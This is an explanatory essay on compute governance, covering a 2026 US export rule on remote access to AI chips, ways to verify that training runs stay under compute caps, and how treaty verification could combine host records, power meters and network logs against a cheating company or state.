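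Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it gives certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

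The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. So a Chinese company that rented just under the limit would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

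National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. Data centres that share work count as one. If a data centre later starts serving a restricted company, it needs permission then, even though its chips haven't moved. Suppliers must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide those records as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers training a model for a restricted company, so the company can't avoid the rule by having an intermediary do the training.

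Everything therefore depends on the customer's identity, which no chip can measure. A shell company in Singapore with a hidden Chinese parent would produce the same power readings and network traffic as a genuine Singaporean company. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion, by saying that Nvidia had counted all the GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A count can show whether chips have left a building, but not who has been renting them.

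Hardware could still help with other parts of the rule. Trusted network cards could show how many chips worked together on a customer's job, which would make it harder to under-report the amount rented. The rule also exempts recommender systems, such as those in online shops, if they contain no generative model. An auditor could probably tell whether a system qualified by reading the code in the host's records, which a power meter couldn't show.

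The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions against remote access, according to Eastland. The Chip Security Act addresses diversion through its tracking requirement. Congress is sensibly treating remote access and diversion as separate problems.

### Proving that a run stayed under a cap

Running time gives the simplest proof. A chip can't exceed its top speed, so the hours it has run set an upper limit on its work. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that is with 8-bit numbers. A company with 16,000 of them could therefore reach 10²⁵ operations in:

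10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 312,500 seconds, or 3.6 days

After that, the company could no longer use cycle counts from its firmware licences to prove that it had stayed under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, because all its GPUs might have worked on one model. Trusted network cards would help by showing which GPUs had worked together. If the largest group had 1,500 GPUs and ran for 30 days, it could have performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the company could prove compliance without counting them. A group of 5,000 could have performed 2.6 × 10²⁵ in the same time, so the company would need better evidence.

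A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider can offer something similar, because providers already record chip-hours and cluster layouts for billing. Ansari rates these records as deployable now. But each provider has only its own records. Ansari cites a RAND model in which a developer splits the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, into 58 jobs of 10²² each. If the providers running those jobs didn't share information, each might see nothing unusual.

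Host records work for larger runs because an auditor can read the code and calculate how much computation it needed. The records have to cover every server, or the company could train on any server left out. Built-in secure processors with reliable counters would give the most exact total.

A power meter can't provide the proof by itself, because an operator can hide a large amount of work within the normal range of energy use. Kimpson and colleagues also had to assume that the declared work ran, which a meter can't confirm. An operator could declare a large permitted job, run only part of it and use the remaining energy for something else.

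Even an accurate total can mislead. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model above the cap, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below. The smaller model's certificate would be accurate but would leave out the teacher's computation. To close the loophole, the certificate would have to count the computation behind every model whose outputs went into the training data, and nobody has yet worked out how to trace all those models.

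### Keeping chips out of large clusters

Here the mechanism has to act before the cluster starts work. Trusted network cards could do this by withholding encryption keys from any group above the limit. A built-in secure processor could do it more thoroughly, because it could also restrict NVLink, which bypasses the network cards.

Both would prevent only fast clusters. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model trained across continents, whose sites exchanged results once every 38 minutes. At the proposed limit of 1 gigabyte per second, 38 minutes is long enough to send the uncompressed changes from a model the size of the largest Llama 3 almost three times. INTELLECT-1 was much smaller than a frontier model, though, so such training might not work well at frontier scale.

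Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI treaties and found that five include limits on bandwidth or delay. One of the five, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, calls the long-term usefulness of such limits increasingly questionable, as Ansari notes.

The other routes can only help enforce a limit on clusters. A regulator could refuse firmware licences to anyone with too many GPUs, but several owners could pool their GPUs. A power meter could detect thousands of GPUs working in step, and a management controller could then turn them off. Host records would show the cluster only after the job had finished.

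### A treaty when a state cheats in secret

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job of checking compliance with a treaty into three parts: watching the chips inspectors know about, making sure new chips are added to this group, and finding hidden ones. Nearly all the mechanisms compared here deal with the first part.

The second part is easier than it looks, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and the parties could halt production as a last resort.

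Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁶ in less than ten months. A treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ would therefore depend on whistleblowers and spies to find sites that could exceed it, however good the equipment in declared data centres was. If all new chips were under control, this search would matter most at the start, when each side declared its existing stock.

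In the declared data centres, the main difficulty is trust. A state could order its own chip designer to sign firmware without the agreed rule, so a rival would gain nothing from a firmware licence on those chips. The rival would gain more from equipment it could supply or inspect itself, such as power meters, network taps and the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues, which doesn't require a processor that both sides trust. Built-in secure processors and host records could add evidence if both sides were allowed to examine them.

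These devices and inspectors depend on each other. Seven of the eight treaty proposals include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one side can demand a visit at short notice if it suspects a violation. Ansari rates inspection as deployable now and points to two precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material and checks them with visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections.

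AI chips are harder to track than uranium because they give off no radiation, but they are easier to count because they can sign messages. At a site with 16,000 GPUs, an inspector could pick some at random and check each one's identity with a signed message. If 160 were missing, testing about 300 would give a 95% chance of noticing. If only 16 were missing, the same chance would require about 2,700 tests. Routine visits are therefore good at detecting the diversion of a whole cluster but poor at detecting the loss of a few chips.

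Inspectors can also check the meters and seals, but they can't watch thousands of machines all the time, so meters and taps have to cover the periods between visits.

### A treaty when a state breaks it openly

Most of this evidence disappears once a state expels the inspectors. The remaining question is how quickly the state can start using its declared chips for forbidden purposes.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from one point. That may be true if a company breaks the rules and its government wants to stop it. But if the state itself openly violates the treaty and is leaving it, the operator answers to that state and can turn the power back on. Their analysis leaves out questions of sovereignty, which matter a great deal here.

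Only a mechanism that works without anyone's continued permission can slow such a state down. If its chips needed weekly licences, the state would have at most a week of normal use before it had to unlock them. A software flaw shared by every chip might make unlocking them easy. Embedded off-switches would probably take much longer to defeat, since the state would have to alter each chip separately. A sealed enclosure could destroy the chips if the state couldn't break it.

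None of this restrains a state that makes enough chips of its own and knows how to remove the controls. If a state relies on imports, the delay would give the other parties time to respond, which could be useful. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches.

### How others rank the options

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Domestic regulators can already use cloud records and restrict access to cloud computing, but the mechanisms that Ansari considers most important for a treaty, apart from inspections and supply-chain controls, still need research. Those needing research include on-chip counters, cryptographic proofs of training, flexHEG and hardware off-switches.

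Ansari also compares three ways to measure computation on a chip:

- Thousands of embedded off-switches have no single point of failure, but no single barrier can protect them. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once the designer adds defences against voltage glitches and power analysis.
- A separate secure processor in an enclosure, as in flexHEG, is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it defeats everything.
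- Existing performance counters cost the least but offer the weakest protection against a hostile operator.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for cooperative companies in the near term and the enclosed processor for treaties. That seems reasonable, but the enclosed processor is less reassuring if, as Petrie and Aarne think, states can probably break the best enclosures. Ansari worries less about this because attacking thousands of chips one at a time would be so expensive, and considers a backdoor planted during manufacturing the more serious threat from a state. Nobody has published the cost of breaking one enclosure, so it's hard to say who is right.

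Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, organise verification into six layers instead:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. taps on the network
3. power meters and other external sensors
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

They expect built-in features to eventually leave the smallest margin of error and external devices to be the best option for existing chips. They expect the three layers that rely on people to be ready first. Their boldest claim is that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They also say operators will probably be able to get around the first three until research makes substantial progress.

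Ansari's scheme treats flexHEG as a way of measuring work on the chip, while Baker and colleagues list it with network taps. Its location affects how soon it could be useful. An interlock in a replacement network card could go into existing servers, whereas a secure processor sealed in with each accelerator would have to wait for new hardware.

Several of the ratings are out of date because of later evidence. In April, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Since then, Rahman and Tajdari have reported a false-alarm rate of about 3% of samples for their classifier, and Kimpson has recorded one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. No one has yet measured the rate in a real data centre.

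Ansari also wrote that energy readings could be converted into approximate amounts of computation. In October, Kimpson and colleagues showed how rough that conversion is when the operator is trying to cheat. Their results are also a problem for the third layer of Baker and colleagues' scheme (Baker co-authored both papers). That layer was always meant to combine power metering with rerunning declared work, which reduces the computation an operator could hide, but not to zero, so the claim that this layer could suffice alone now looks optimistic.

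Ansari was too pessimistic about the reach of confidential computing. The taxonomy says that Nvidia's version didn't yet support work on several GPUs, but Nvidia's version already covered eight in a server and now covers whole racks. Ansari was too optimistic in thinking that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a hostile state was narrowing. The theft of signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment suggests that the gap is still very wide. Software location checks, which Ansari rated as near-term, have moved faster than expected, since Nvidia is about to require many customers to use them.

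### A licence that depends on three records

Since every route has gaps, a regulator might combine several. Suppose a company has 16,000 GPUs in 2,000 servers, and the law forbids it to use more than 10²⁵ operations on a model without approval. Each GPU needs a new firmware licence every week.

1. The regulator registers every GPU, server, power meter and trusted network card.
2. During the week, attested software on the host processors logs the code and data that each server uses. The meters record power, and the network cards record which servers exchanged data and how much.
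3. At the end of the week, the company declares which jobs ran, on which GPUs and when.
4. The regulator checks that the host records cover every server and contain only the declared jobs.
5. It checks that the power readings match those jobs, and reruns a random sample on its own GPUs to find out how much energy they should use.
6. It checks that only the declared groups of servers worked together, and adds the week's computation to the running total for each model.
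7. If all three records agree, it signs the next licences. If they don't, it signs licences for two days and sends an inspector. If the company can't explain the difference, the GPUs stop.

Now suppose the company declares that 12,000 GPUs are answering chatbot users, but secretly trains a forbidden model on them. At 40% of their 16-bit speed, the GPUs would need about 24 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested against power monitoring slowed training by 28–69%. That would lengthen the training run to 33–78 days, so the company would have to pass 4 to 11 weekly checks.

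| Record | What the regulator expects | What the company has to falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Host records | Chatbot software on 1,500 servers | Signed logs for all 1,500, with stolen keys or a bug in the logging software |
| Power readings | The uneven pattern of inference | The pattern itself, or the meter |
| Network logs | Data moving within small groups of servers | The logs, by using hidden cables or altered cards, or the traffic, by exchanging results rarely |

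The false records must also match one another, which is much harder than fooling one detector. If the forged logs show a busy afternoon on one group of servers, power use and traffic there have to rise at the same time.

The records also fill some of one another's gaps. Host records and reruns can confirm that declared work ran, which a meter can't. If the operator restarts a server with ordinary software, host records can't cover it, but the meter would show that the server was busy while its log was empty. A small amount of hidden work that uses little energy could still fit within the normal variation, because, as Kimpson and colleagues explain, nothing the company declares can raise the minimum energy that a hidden operation needs.

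The licence is the weak point because the company might find a firmware flaw that lets the GPUs run without one. It would then no longer have to falsify three records to pass the checks and keep its licences. The records would still expose the company, so the combination would still work as verification, but the regulator would have to stop the company by other means, such as the police.

### When the records fail together

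Suppose, purely for illustration, that the host records would miss the hidden run 20% of the time, the power readings 10% and the network logs 30%. If these failures were independent, the chance that all three would miss it would be:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The combination would catch the run 99.4% of the time, compared with 90% for the best single record. This figure comes from multiplying the company's chances of escaping each record, which is valid only if escaping one doesn't make it more likely to escape the others.

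Now add a 5% chance that a single event defeats all three. The chance of escaping becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.006 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

That is about nine times higher. Making the individual detectors better would barely help, because the chance could never fall below 5%.

Nvidia makes the GPUs, their firmware and many of the network cards, so one stolen key or planted weakness might affect several records. The same technicians might install the meters and the cards. A verifier might also use the host records to decide which power readings count as normal. If the company had forged those records from the start, the detector would be calibrated to treat hidden training as normal and would fail silently, as Kimpson's monitor did with bad recordings.

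One trick, having groups of servers exchange results rarely, can also weaken two records at once. The network logs show less traffic. The groups no longer have to pause at the same moment, so the rhythm in the building's power supply would probably be weaker.

Weekly checks have the same problem. If a company had an independent 50% chance of passing each one, it would pass four in a row only about 6% of the time. But a forged log that passes in the first week will probably pass in the second. Surprise inspections and changes to the sampling would make the checks differ more from week to week.

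A regulator can reduce these shared failures by buying the meters and network cards from different makers, having separate teams install them and recording the reference readings under supervision. Network taps and power sensors, two of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call largely independent, both depend on site access and on secure computers to analyse the results. A whistleblower depends on neither, so a good whistleblower programme might add more to this design than a fourth sensor.

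Combining records also raises more false alarms, because honest mistakes add up. If each record wrongly disagreed with the declaration in 1% of weeks, at least one would do so in about 3% of weeks, or roughly three times every two years. The real rate could be much higher, because Meta's Llama 3 run had about 60 interruptions a week, and each could leave a gap in a log or an odd dip in power. The regulator would have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat could exploit.

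It could instead act only when two of the three records disagreed with the declaration. With the same 1% error rates, and if the errors were independent, it would act by mistake about once in 65 years. But the chance of catching the hidden run would fall from 99.4% to about 90%, no better than with the power readings alone. Another option is for any single disagreement to trigger a two-day licence and a visit, with a shutdown only if the inspector finds something. This would preserve most of the ability to detect hidden runs without stopping 16,000 GPUs because of a faulty meter.
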